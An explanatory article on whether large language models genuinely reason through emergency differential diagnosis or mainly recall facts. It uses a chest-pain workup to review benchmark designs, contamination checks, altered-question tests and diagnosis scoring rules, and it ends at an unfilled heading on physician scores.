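# Can large language models reason through differential diagnosis and rule-out workups, or only recall medical facts?

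## What an emergency workup requires

A differential diagnosis is a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, usually with the most likely first. Doctors draw up the list early, then narrow it through questions, examinations and tests. This whole process is called the workup. In an emergency department, much of it involves ruling out dangerous conditions, which means gathering enough evidence to show that they are too unlikely to pursue further.

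Large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text that produce text in answer to a prompt, now pass medical licensing exams. But Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Before the Answer* that in such an exam the model gets a complete case and a short list of possible answers. An emergency doctor starts with a complaint and a few measurements, and has to decide what to find out, in what order, and when to stop. Researchers disagree about whether LLMs can do that work or can only recall the facts it draws on. Judging their evidence requires some understanding of the work, and a case of chest pain illustrates most of it.

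### From arrival to disposition

The *Guideline for the Evaluation and Diagnosis of Chest Pain* (Gulati, Levy et al., 2021) reports that chest pain accounts for more than 6.5 million emergency visits a year in the United States. Among adults, only injuries account for more. About 5.1% of chest-pain patients have an acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions, including heart attacks, in which the heart muscle suddenly gets too little blood. More than half of chest-pain patients have a cause outside the heart.

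Suppose a man of 58 with high blood pressure arrives ninety minutes after a sudden, severe pain in his chest that spread to his back. A nurse takes his pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level and assigns him a place in the queue. This is triage, which sorts patients by how urgently they need care. The doctor first looks mostly at how stable he is, including whether he is sweating, struggling to breathe or close to collapse. The complaint recorded at triage is only a starting point. In the 9,302 chest-pain visits that Wu and colleagues collected from a hospital database, a fifth of the patients had come through triage with another complaint, such as breathlessness, palpitations or weakness.

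Next comes the list of causes, which for chest pain is very long. Wu and colleagues needed 94 different diagnoses to cover just half of their visits. Nobody checks every entry. Doctors pull out the cannot-miss diagnoses, the conditions they must consider even when unlikely, because missing one could kill or disable the patient. For sudden chest pain Wu and colleagues name five, and the case report *An Incidental Myxoma Hidden in Chest Pain* gives nearly the same list. (Gulati and colleagues add rupture of the oesophagus.)

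Each of the five has its own test. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and an echocardiogram is an ultrasound scan of the heart. Troponin is a protein that injured heart muscle releases into the blood. D-dimer is a fragment that dissolving clots leave in the blood. CT angiography is a scan that uses injected dye to show the blood vessels.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Test that addresses it | What to watch for |
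|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Part of the heart muscle dies for lack of blood | ECG, then troponin, often twice | A normal first ECG does not exclude it |
| Pulmonary embolism | A clot blocks an artery in the lung | D-dimer if an embolism is unlikely, otherwise CT angiography of the lungs | D-dimer also rises in many other conditions |
| Aortic dissection | The inner wall of the body's main artery tears | CT angiography, or ultrasound from inside the oesophagus | A normal chest X-ray does not exclude it |
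| Pneumothorax | Air collects between the lung and the chest wall | Chest X-ray | In the severe "tension" form, doctors treat before any X-ray |
| Cardiac tamponade | Fluid around the heart keeps it from filling | Echocardiogram | Fluid can be present without tamponade |

The ECG comes first, within ten minutes of arrival, because patients with one particular pattern go straight to a procedure that reopens the blocked artery. This man's ECG is normal, but he could still have a coronary syndrome. Gulati and colleagues report that up to 6% of patients with a developing coronary syndrome go home after a normal ECG. His troponin is too low to detect. If the pain had begun at least three hours before he arrived, doctors could reasonably have excluded a heart attack from that single reading on a high-sensitivity test. It began ninety minutes before, so he needs a second sample one to three hours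 after the first.

The X-ray shows no collapsed lung and the echocardiogram shows no fluid around the heart. The remaining concern is aortic dissection, a tear in the aorta. A normal troponin result does little to rule it out, because troponin measures injury to the heart muscle and a dissection may cause none. Sudden pain that spreads to the back is a recognised warning sign of dissection in someone with high blood pressure. The doctor therefore orders CT angiography, which *Use of POCUS in Chest Pain and Dyspnea in Emergency Department* calls a gold standard for this diagnosis, even though heart attacks are far more common. The order of the tests also matters, because the blood thinners that help in a heart attack can kill a patient with a torn aorta.

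The scan shows an intact aorta. An embolism was unlikely from the start, because the man has neither breathlessness nor a fast pulse, and over 90% of patients with an embolism have both. A normal D-dimer makes it even less likely. When the second troponin is as low as the first, the doctor stops testing and decides on the disposition, which is whether the patient goes home, stays for observation, or moves to a ward or an operating theatre. According to *Role of CT and MRI in Cardiac Emergencies*, whether a patient with chest pain can safely go home is among the most common and contentious questions that emergency doctors face. This man goes home with a follow-up appointment and a discharge diagnosis of "chest pain".

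### What a test result is worth

The following terms describe how the doctor's estimates changed. The *pre-test probability* of a condition is how likely it is before a test result is known, and the *post-test probability* is how likely it is afterwards. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and *specificity* is the share of people without it who test negative.

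A pulse that differs between the limbs is a sign of aortic dissection, but only 30% of patients with dissection have it, so an even pulse does little to rule out the condition. When the difference occurs with severe pain of abrupt onset and a widened shadow around the aorta on X-ray, the probability of dissection is above 80%, according to Gulati and colleagues. High-sensitivity troponin, by contrast, is more useful for ruling out a diagnosis. It detects almost any injury to heart muscle, so a low reading is strong evidence against a heart attack, but a high reading is less conclusive because valve disease and inherited thickening of the heart can also raise it.

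The *likelihood ratio* of a test result is the factor by which that result multiplies the odds of the condition, and it is calculated from the test's sensitivity and specificity. A result with a ratio well above 1 makes the condition more likely, one with a ratio close to 0 makes it much less likely, and one with a ratio near 1 barely changes the odds. Because the ratio multiplies the odds from before the test, the same result can leave one patient safe to go home while another, whose odds were higher to begin with, still needs a scan.

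The last term is the *testing threshold*, the probability below which a test would do more expected harm than good, counting false alarms, radiation, delay and cost. This threshold is never zero. Gulati and colleagues class a patient as low-risk when the chance of death or a major cardiac event within 30 days is under 1%, and consider it reasonable to send such a patient home without admission or urgent heart tests. The evidence for this cutoff is fairly strong. In 15 studies with more than 9,600 patients, 99.8% of those cleared by a high-sensitivity troponin protocol survived 30 days without a heart attack. Earlier guidelines broadly recommended a stress test within 72 hours, but Gulati and colleagues found no evidence that it improves outcomes for low-risk patients.

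### Why excluding danger often comes before naming the disease

The man went home without anyone knowing why his chest had hurt, which is a normal result. A torn aorta can kill within hours, while a strained muscle or acid reflux can wait for a family doctor, so the emergency department spends its time on the dangerous causes. Benign causes are also more common, and Gulati and colleagues warn that testing everyone liberally leads to unnecessary investigations and costs.

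According to *Acute patients discharged without an established diagnosis*, 15% to 50% of acute hospital discharges carry only a nonspecific diagnosis. *Non-cardiac chest pain patients in the emergency department*, a retrospective study of 1,341 visits, found that 45% of the patients left with "non-specific chest pain". Another 45% left with a musculoskeletal diagnosis, and nine out of ten of those diagnoses were no more specific than the chest wall.

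Emergency workups do miss some dangerous conditions. Studies of patients who leave with a nonspecific diagnosis have reported 30-day death rates of 0.8% to 3%. It is unclear how many of those deaths a better workup would have prevented, since some of these patients are old or have other illnesses.

The easiest way to score a model is to check whether its final diagnosis matches the one in the record, but in the emergency department that is often not what matters most. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared OpenAI's o1 with physicians on emergency records and acknowledge that emergency decisions often depend on triage, disposition and immediate management. A model could name the right disease in most cases and still be unsafe if the cases it gets wrong are torn aortas. It could also do the workup well and correctly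 end with "chest pain, cause unknown".

### How researchers turn a workup into a test

*Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (Ledley and Lusted, 1959) used symbolic logic, probability and value theory to describe how physicians reason. Brodeur and colleagues credit Ledley and Lusted with proposing patient cases as the standard for evaluating diagnostic programs. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) adopts Ledley and Lusted's description of diagnosis as a loop in which the physician gathers evidence, revises the probability of each condition on the list, chooses the next test, and repeats until reaching a diagnosis.

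Most later tests left out the loop. They usually use vignettes, which are written patient cases. The best-known are the clinicopathological conference (CPC) cases of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, difficult published cases that developers have used to test diagnostic programs for decades. Even a very hard vignette can reveal a lot about the diagnosis, because whoever edited it generally knew the answer when choosing which details to keep, and so has already done part of the doctor's work. Real records have a milder form of the same problem. Wu and colleagues found that the patient history in a hospital discharge summary often states the diagnosis, so they used an LLM to rewrite each history as it would have stood on arrival, then checked the result for leaks.

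A gated evaluation restores the loop by showing the model or physician only the opening of the case and revealing further findings only on request. This format suits an agent, an LLM that acts in steps, for example by ordering a test, reading the result and choosing what to do next. In the gated environment of Wu and colleagues, the agent starts from the triage record and the history on arrival. At each of up to 20 steps, it writes an interpretation of the evidence so far, then either orders something at a price it can see or gives a diagnosis. Because the environment relies on real records, it has no result to return for a test that the treating team never ran, however sensible the order was.

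Many of the newer systems are also reasoning models, LLMs trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's o1 is an early example. What is known about doctors suggests looking for evidence of reasoning somewhere other than in these written steps.

### Telling reasoning from recall

Experienced doctors recall a great deal. Psychologists describe diagnosis as a mix of two processes, one fast and based on recognising patterns, the other slow and analytical. According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, recognition produces the hypotheses and analysis checks them. Recognition can be very quick; radiologists detected abnormalities in medical images with about 70% accuracy after 200 milliseconds. Much of the knowledge behind it takes the form of illness scripts, which are mental summaries of who gets a disease, what it does to the body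 and how it looks. Emergency doctors rely on recognition more than most doctors because they work under what *Accuracy of 'My Gut Feeling'* calls "bounded rationality", with limited information, certainty and time.

Slow thinking does not guarantee a right answer either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent benefit. We therefore can't fault a model for answering instantly, or give it much credit for writing out a long chain of steps. Diagnosis depends partly on recall, but a model that can only recall runs into trouble when a patient doesn't fit a familiar pattern.

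Mehandru and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks often conflate clinical reasoning with knowledge recall and diagnostic accuracy. They define clinical reasoning as updating beliefs as evidence accumulates. This definition is useful because outsiders can check whether a model meets it, and can check for a handful of related signs, without looking inside the model.

One sign that a model is reasoning is that its answers change when the facts of a case change, but not when only the wording does. If the 58-year-old's pain is described as "ripping" instead of "tearing", the list of causes should stay the same. If the pain began five hours before arrival instead of ninety minutes, one undetectable troponin is enough to exclude a heart attack, and the plan should change. A model that has only memorised a similar case may list different causes in the first example or keep the same plan in the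 second.

An emergency workup also requires deciding what information to collect. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* stresses that this is part of clinical reasoning, though people outside medicine may overlook it. While heart attack and aortic dissection are both still possible, a model that reasons should ask for findings that distinguish them, such as the pulse in each arm or a scan of the aorta, rather than order every available blood test.

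When a result arrives, a model should adjust its probabilities by the right amount as well as in the right direction. A clear CT scan should make a dissection much less likely, while an even pulse should barely change the estimate. The right amount is hard to determine. Mehandru and colleagues asked emergency physicians to rate, on a five-point scale, how each new finding changed the likelihood of each diagnosis, and two physicians working independently chose the same score only 52.6% of the time. A small difference between a model's score and the doctors' is therefore weak evidence of a mistake, but a model that treats evidence against a dissection as evidence for one is clearly wrong.

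The remaining sign is stopping the workup at the right time. Stopping too early is called premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis before properly checking the alternatives, and it is also a common cause of diagnostic error among doctors. Stopping too late exposes the patient to tests that can no longer change the decision. The man with the normal ECG needed a second troponin before going home, but he did not need to stay for a stress test after it.

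## Checking whether a correct answer was recalled or worked out

Language models now do very well on medical licensing questions. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models on the 1,273 test questions of MedQA-USMLE, a public collection based on the United States licensing exam. The two best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus, both got 94.7% right in late September 2026. The pass mark is about 60%, and the usual reference figure for human experts is 87%. Every model passed, including Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware. The fourteen did not include OpenAI's GPT-6 models or the flagship Claude and Gemini models, so today's best score may be slightly higher. Only 12 of the questions were missed by all twelve models in the main comparison.

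The models did less well against experts on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams that mostly test single facts. The best model score was 83.8%, compared with 90% for experts. This would be surprising if models could only recall facts, because MedMCQA tests recall more directly than the other sets. But part of the gap comes from questions with garbled options.

A model that scores 94.7% may have reached any given correct answer by working through the case, recognising the right answer among the four options, or remembering the question from its training data. The score doesn't distinguish between these, because each earns the same mark.

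Answer options can contain clues to the correct answer. *PersianMedQA* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview chose correctly 35.6% of the time when it saw only the four options and not the question, compared with 25% expected from guessing. It scored 46.8% on medical ethics, because options that mention informed consent or patient autonomy tend to be correct.

A model can also pick the right option but reject the others for false reasons. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) graded the reasons that four fairly small models gave for rejecting the wrong options on Spain's residency exam. Qwen3-8B gave a false reason for rejecting a wrong option in 38% of its correct answers, and the three larger models did so in 13% to 19% of theirs. Confidence was no lower on these answers than on soundly argued ones. This kind of mistake matters in a workup because a false reason for dismissing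 an aortic dissection is dangerous even if this particular patient turns out to have something else.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also removed the answer options and asked for free-text answers. Average accuracy across three question sets fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna held up best, falling from 89.8% to 65.9%, while Google's two MedGemma models, which have extra medical training, lost the most. These drops somewhat overstate the problem. One MedMCQA question asks for "the true statement" about a child's molar, which nobody could answer without seeing the statements. The grading model also accepted only the answer in the key, although a different next step might sometimes be reasonable. Still, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18 points even on MedQA, whose questions mostly describe a patient. Free-text accuracy is more relevant to emergency medicine because doctors there don't get a list of options.

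### Altering familiar questions

A model that has worked out an answer should still answer correctly when the question's format changes, and should change its answer when the deciding facts change. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of format in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "none of the other answers". A clinician's review left 68 questions where the new option was clearly correct. Six models then answered both versions of these questions, writing out their reasoning each time.

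| Model | Original, correct of 68 | Altered, correct of 68 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

The two reasoning models' scores fell least. The order of the next three is uncertain because the article's text doesn't match its table. The rows above follow the table, but the text gives GPT-4o the smallest drop of the three (18 questions), followed by Claude (23) and Gemini (25). A press summary, Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*, repeats the text's figure for ChatGPT and says DeepSeek got six questions wrong. DeepSeek got eleven wrong, and six is the difference between its two scores.

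Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical reasoning stays the same in both versions, so a lower score suggests pattern matching. But the alteration also makes the questions harder. Normally, a candidate can get the mark by noticing that one option fits better than the rest. With "none of the other answers" on the list, the candidate has to be sure that every other option is wrong, including any that would be a sensible second choice. Doctors might lose marks too, but Bedi and colleagues did not test any. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* (2024) had used the same substitution and deliberately left humans out, because people would easily notice that the same option was always right. The smaller drop for reasoning models doesn't show whether pattern matching or added difficulty lowered the scores, because a more capable model would also cope better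 with harder questions.

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, did include doctors. They wrote 100 new questions, called mARC-QA, each of which sets up a familiar pattern and then adds a detail that means the pattern doesn't apply. One describes a patient on blood thinners who was born without a brain. In exam questions, patients on blood thinners often have a brain bleed, but this patient can't. In a question about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 suggested using the forehead, which is impossible. About half of the questions also offered seeking more information as an option, and this was sometimes the correct answer.

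Five physicians averaged 66% on these questions, while the best models scored 52% (DeepSeek-R1), 50% (DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 48% (o1). The questions were hard for people too, but the physicians did better than every model, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the models' low scores. Training a model to reason seems to have helped very little here, since DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, scored within two points of DeepSeek-R1. However, five physicians is a small group, and on 20 of the questions, most of them were wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of those. The models are also about two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

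A better test changes the facts of a case but keeps the format. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The cases in each pair share most of their details, but the second has different deciding evidence, so the correct diagnosis changes to a rival disease. Chen and colleagues counted how often a model that got the first case right gave the same diagnosis, now wrong, for the second. Psychologists call this habit of sticking with a familiar solution the Einstellung effect.

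| Model | First case correct | Both cases correct | Kept the old diagnosis, of those with the first case correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 11.3% | 46.1% |

GPT-5 therefore missed the change in about half of the cases it had seemed to understand. Pulmonary embolism, which is especially dangerous to miss in an emergency department, was among the diseases where it made this error most often. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the disease's overlap with common conditions such as flu and anxiety.

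The low scores on the first cases don't necessarily show poor reasoning. Chen and colleagues started from a synthetic dataset that gives a probability for each possible diagnosis, and they kept only cases where the top two were less than half a percentage point apart. Even a perfect reasoner could have chosen the "wrong" one. This is less of a problem in the second cases, because the new evidence is supposed to break the tie. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96.1% of them. But no physicians took the test, so we don't know how often a doctor would also have kept the old diagnosis.

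Translating a case changes its wording but not its medical facts. Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, gave five models 180 cases in French and in English. Two physicians marked each answer out of 18 for the diagnosis and the reasoning behind it. Four models scored higher in English, by an average of 0.91 points for Llama 3.1 405B, 0.78 for the small medical model BioMistral-7B, 0.49 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.37 for DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's o3 showed no overall difference.

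These gaps are small, and only Llama's final diagnoses were measurably less accurate in French. The difference was mostly in the reasoning. For example, three of the models were less likely to mention relevant alternative diagnoses in French. The physicians wrote the cases in French and translated them into English, so poor translation is unlikely to explain the gaps. The result for o3 is hard to interpret because its median score was a perfect 18 in both languages, which leaves little room for a difference to appear, and because the two physicians often disagreed about the marks it did lose.

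### Looking for contamination

Contamination means that the test cases were in the model's training data. This is a real possibility for MedQA, because many websites carry copies of its questions. Developers rarely disclose what they trained on, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs.

Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to write the question. Qwen 3.7 Plus produced a matching question most often, 26.8% of the time, followed by GPT-5.6 Luna at 25.9%. On average, models scored 88.4% on the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest. Without the answer options, they scored 62.9% and 48.4%, a wider gap.

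The researchers' follow-up checks suggest that the models inferred the questions rather than remembered them. A model can often infer what a question is about from four distinctive options. Two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 120 successful reconstructions. Both judged that 107 could have come from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and neither found one that repeated a distinctive detail of the original. In another check, the models saw the first half of a question and had to complete it word for word. Telling them which dataset it came from did not change how closely their completions matched the original on average, and near-exact completions were very rare. Easy questions are probably also easier to reconstruct, which would explain part of the gap in accuracy.

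The comparison of model sizes supports the same conclusion. Within each company's pair of models, the larger one scored 8.7 points higher on average. The questions that only the larger model got right were ones it was less likely than usual to reconstruct, whereas if it led because it had memorised more of the test, it should have gained most on questions it could reconstruct. Its lead also grew when the answer options were removed, from 10.1 to 13.4 points on the three sets that allow the comparison. The gap between smaller models and the best ones therefore looks narrower on a multiple-choice exam than it would be in a clinic.

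Another approach is to compare a model's performance on cases from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) did this with 143 clinicopathological conference cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in their preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They tested o1-preview, an early version of o1 with a cutoff of October 2023. It included the correct diagnosis in its list of possible diagnoses for 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones. If the cutoff made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than half the time (p = 0.59).

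That is reassuring, but the comparison is weak. Given the overall rate of 78.3%, the percentages imply that only 34 of the 143 cases came after the cutoff, so a real drop of 20 percentage points could easily go undetected. The result makes it unlikely that memory accounts for most of the score, but it could still account for some of it.

At Microsoft, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) used the same series of cases in a gated evaluation, reported in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They held back the 56 newest of their 304 cases, from 2024 and 2025, until they had finished designing their system. The system was about as accurate on these as on the other 248. AI systems tended to do slightly better on the new cases than on the full set, whereas memorisation would have made them do worse. One caption overstates the separation by calling the new cases "provably outside the training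 corpora", since the text says only that most of them appeared after the models' cutoffs. But the Microsoft comparison and the one for o1-preview used different models and formats, and neither showed the sharp drop that heavy memorisation would cause.

Writing new questions avoids relying on publication dates to check for recall. Six leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote 300 difficult exam questions for *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026). A search of the main public question sets found no exact or near copies. The models each scored between 85.7% and 91.7%. On a sample of 90 questions, physicians scored 85.6% and the models together scored 94.4%, counting an answer as correct if at least three of the six got it right. That difference could be due to chance.

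High scores on medical exams therefore don't depend on having seen the exact questions. But these questions may have suited the models, because the same six models wrote them, voted on which ones were valid and then took the exam. A question needed four of the six votes to be included, so questions that most of the models misunderstood may have been left out.

The strongest protection against contamination is to keep the cases secret. Brodeur and colleagues also tested o1-preview on six "landmark" cases from an older study of diagnostic software. The owners of the cases have never released them publicly, to prevent memorisation. Each answer earned points for the possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 97% for o1-preview and 92% for GPT-4. Physicians scored 76% when they could use GPT-4 and 74% when they used conventional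 resources. With only six cases, the estimated lead of o1-preview over physicians using conventional resources ranged from roughly zero to 41 points, which is too imprecise to establish how much better it was. But it is hard to see how o1-preview could have scored 97% by remembering cases that were never published.

Ruling out contamination excludes only one kind of recall. A model that has never seen a case may still recognise the disease from thousands of similar descriptions, much as an experienced doctor does, and this works well on typical cases. The MedEinst pairs are difficult because most of the description still fits the original diagnosis, and the model has to notice the few details that don't.

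### Supplying the facts that separate two diagnoses

Researchers can find out what a model lacks by supplying it and checking whether the score improves. *Decisions by Discrimination* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) noted that competing diagnoses often share all but a few symptoms. The researchers used a separate model, GPT-5 mini, to search textbooks and write a short note for each answer option, giving the conditions that would favour that option over the others. Five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size) then answered MedQA questions with and without the notes. This version of MedQA has five options per question, so guessing would score 20%.

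| What the model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only, direct answer | 63.4% |
| Question and general medical notes on each option | 64.7% |
| Question and discriminating notes | 71.3% |
| Question, with an instruction to reason step by step | 71.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning and raw textbook passages | 66.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning and discriminating notes | 75.5% |
| Discriminating notes without the question | 41.1% |

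More medical text did not help much by itself. General notes added about one point, and raw textbook passages made step-by-step answers worse. The discriminating notes added about eight points to direct answers and four to step-by-step answers. Part of that gain may come from hints about the answer, because GPT-5 mini, the stronger model that wrote the notes, was given the question, the options and the key findings. With the notes alone, the models scored 41%, twice as well as guessing. This was still far below the 71% they scored when they also had the patient's case, so they still had to match the notes to the patient.

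These smaller models, at least, seem to miss the particular fact that tells two likely answers apart. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy as much as the notes did without adding any information, so the models must already have had some of the knowledge they needed and failed to use it when they answered directly. Combining the notes with step-by-step reasoning worked better than either alone, so the models probably lacked some facts and overlooked others.

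MedEinst suggests that larger models also overlook deciding symptoms. GPT-5 ignored the deciding symptom in more than 35% of its errors. When it did mention the symptom, it usually either failed to analyse it properly or explained it away to keep the original diagnosis. Chen and colleagues tried to correct this with an agent built on Qwen3-32B. The agent looks up evidence that separates the candidate diagnoses, compares it with the case, and marks down any diagnosis whose expected signs are missing. This raised the share of pairs with both cases correct from 11.9% to 19.9%. Practice on similar cases, with corrections from GPT-5, raised it to 24.2%. The agent still failed on about three-quarters of the pairs, so looking up the right facts is not enough.

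### Tracing a diagnosis inside the model

In all of these tests, researchers infer from the answer how the model reached it. They can also look for the steps inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a team at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled a short case. A woman 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. Asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about, the model suggested visual disturbances.

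This question makes sense if the doctor suspects pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy that can affect vision. The condition is not named in the prompt or in the suggested symptom. The researchers used a method that breaks the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts, and traces how they influence one another. The patient's symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, which in turn activated features for its other signs, including visual disturbances. Features for other possible diagnoses, such as gallbladder disease, were also active, but more weakly. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model suggested a different symptom that better fitted one of those other diagnoses.

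The suppression experiment makes this good evidence because it shows that the unstated diagnosis helped to cause the question. In this case, the model did not go straight from a list of symptoms to a familiar phrase. Altered exam questions can't show that directly, and neither can a written explanation, which may not match what the model did.

One traced example can't show how often this happens. The researchers reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successful cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also a small model, even by 2025 standards, and larger models may work differently. The case is close to a textbook description of pre-eclampsia, so the model could have recalled both that these symptoms suggest pre-eclampsia and that pre-eclampsia can disturb vision. A more demanding test would be to trace the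 model on something like a MedEinst pair and check whether its internal diagnosis changes when the deciding symptom does.

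## Listing the possible causes, including the dangerous ones

An emergency workup begins with a list of what could be wrong. Two studies published in April 2026 seem to disagree about whether LLMs can write a good one. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models and found that differential diagnosis was their weakest skill. The press release from their hospital group, Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, put the failure rate above 80% for every model, though the article itself reports failure rates "often exceeding 0.80". Seventeen days later, Brodeur and colleagues reported in *Science* that OpenAI's o1-preview had included the correct diagnosis in its list for 78.3% of 143 difficult cases. They concluded that LLMs had surpassed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning.

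The two studies used different tasks and scoring rules, which probably accounts for most of the apparent conflict between their results. A better model can't explain the gap, because o1-preview dates from September 2024 and the 21 models in the other study included its successor o1, as well as GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

### What each study asked for

Rao and colleagues used 29 vignettes from the *MSD Manual*, a reference work for doctors that also publishes teaching cases. Each vignette describes a patient in stages, beginning with age, sex and symptoms and later adding examination findings and laboratory results. Select-all-that-apply questions along the way cover possible causes, tests, the final diagnosis, treatment and miscellaneous topics. Each model went through every vignette three times and received the next batch of information even if its last answer was wrong.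 One of nine medical students then matched each free-text answer to the options in the manual's answer key.

Rao and colleagues gave the models no web search and left optional reasoning settings off. This probably held back models such as Claude 4.5 Opus, which can answer with or without extended reasoning. The researchers describe the results as a baseline rather than the best the models could do.

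Brodeur and colleagues used clinicopathological conference cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They gave o1-preview the presentation of each case, and it listed possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. Two attending physicians (doctors who have finished their specialist training) compared the list with the diagnosis established in the published case. The model usually had many test results before it had to answer.

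Rao and colleagues asked models for every reasonable cause early in a teaching case, while Brodeur and colleagues asked for one particular disease late in an unusual case. A model could be good at one of these tasks without being good at the other.

### Marking one list by two rules

Rao and colleagues counted an answer as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. Their failure rate is the share of questions a model failed.

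Brodeur and colleagues used the Bond score, which Bond and colleagues developed in 2012 to compare diagnostic programs. *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge* (Chan, Xu and Lv, 2025) sets out a similar scale in full, which has no score of 1.

| Score | Closest match to the true diagnosis anywhere in the list |
|---|---|
| 5 | The diagnosis itself |
| 4 | Something very close to it |
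| 3 | Something closely related that might have helped |
| 2 | Something related that probably wouldn't have helped |
| 0 | Nothing close |

The score doesn't depend on the other entries in the list or on the position of the right one. In one sample answer from the preprint by Brodeur and colleagues, the patient had an infection with *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals. o1-preview named anthrax as the most likely diagnosis and put the right infection third, and the answer still scored 5. Across all 143 cases, o1-preview ranked the correct diagnosis first in 52%. Its success rate rises to 97.9% if near misses and merely helpful suggestions also count.

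To see how much the two rules differ, suppose the 58-year-old man with sudden chest pain turned out to have a torn aorta. A question lists eight possible causes. In the answer key, heart attack, pulmonary embolism, aortic dissection, pneumothorax and cardiac tamponade are correct, and gallstones, shingles and asthma are incorrect. A model selects dissection, heart attack, pulmonary embolism and pneumothorax.

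This answer fails under Rao and colleagues' rule because it omits tamponade, but it gets full marks under the Bond score because it includes dissection. The table adds other answers the model might have given. Its third column shows one natural way to give partial credit, by counting how many of the eight options the model correctly included or left out.

| The model's list | Fully correct? | Options handled correctly | Bond score |
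|---|---|---|---|
| All five dangerous causes | Yes | 8 of 8 | 5 |
| All except tamponade | No | 7 of 8 | 5 |
| All five, plus gallstones | No | 7 of 8 | 5 |
| Dissection only | No | 4 of 8 | 5 |
| All except dissection | No | 7 of 8 | 3 or lower |

Neither rule is much use for judging safety in this example. The strict rule penalizes an unnecessary mention of gallstones as much as omitting aortic dissection. The Bond score penalizes leaving out dissection only because this man had one. If he had had a heart attack instead, a list without dissection could have scored 5, even though a doctor who never considered dissection might have given him blood thinners too early.

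The strict rule also produces high failure rates even when a model's answers are fairly good. If a model judges each of the eight options correctly 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all eight right only 17% of the time, a failure rate of 83%. At 90% per option, it would still fail more than half of the questions. Questions with one correct answer are much easier to pass, and final-diagnosis questions are presumably closer to that type.

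Rao and colleagues also report accuracy, which appears to give partial credit. By this measure, the models scored about 75% on differential diagnosis, according to an analysis on the medical website Peter Attia MD, and between about 85% and 95% on final diagnosis. The press release contrasts final diagnoses that were right more than 90% of the time with differentials that failed more than 80% of the time. This seems to compare a lenient score for final diagnosis with a strict score for differential diagnosis. HealthDay (2026) gives the strict failure rate for final diagnosis as less than 40%, which would be an odd way to describe it if every model had failed less than 10% of the time.

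Models still do worst on differential diagnosis when it is scored by the same measure as final diagnosis. In Rao and colleagues' regression, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis questions than on final diagnosis questions, after accounting for differences between questions. This is a real weakness, but a much smaller one than the press release suggests.

### How physicians would have scored

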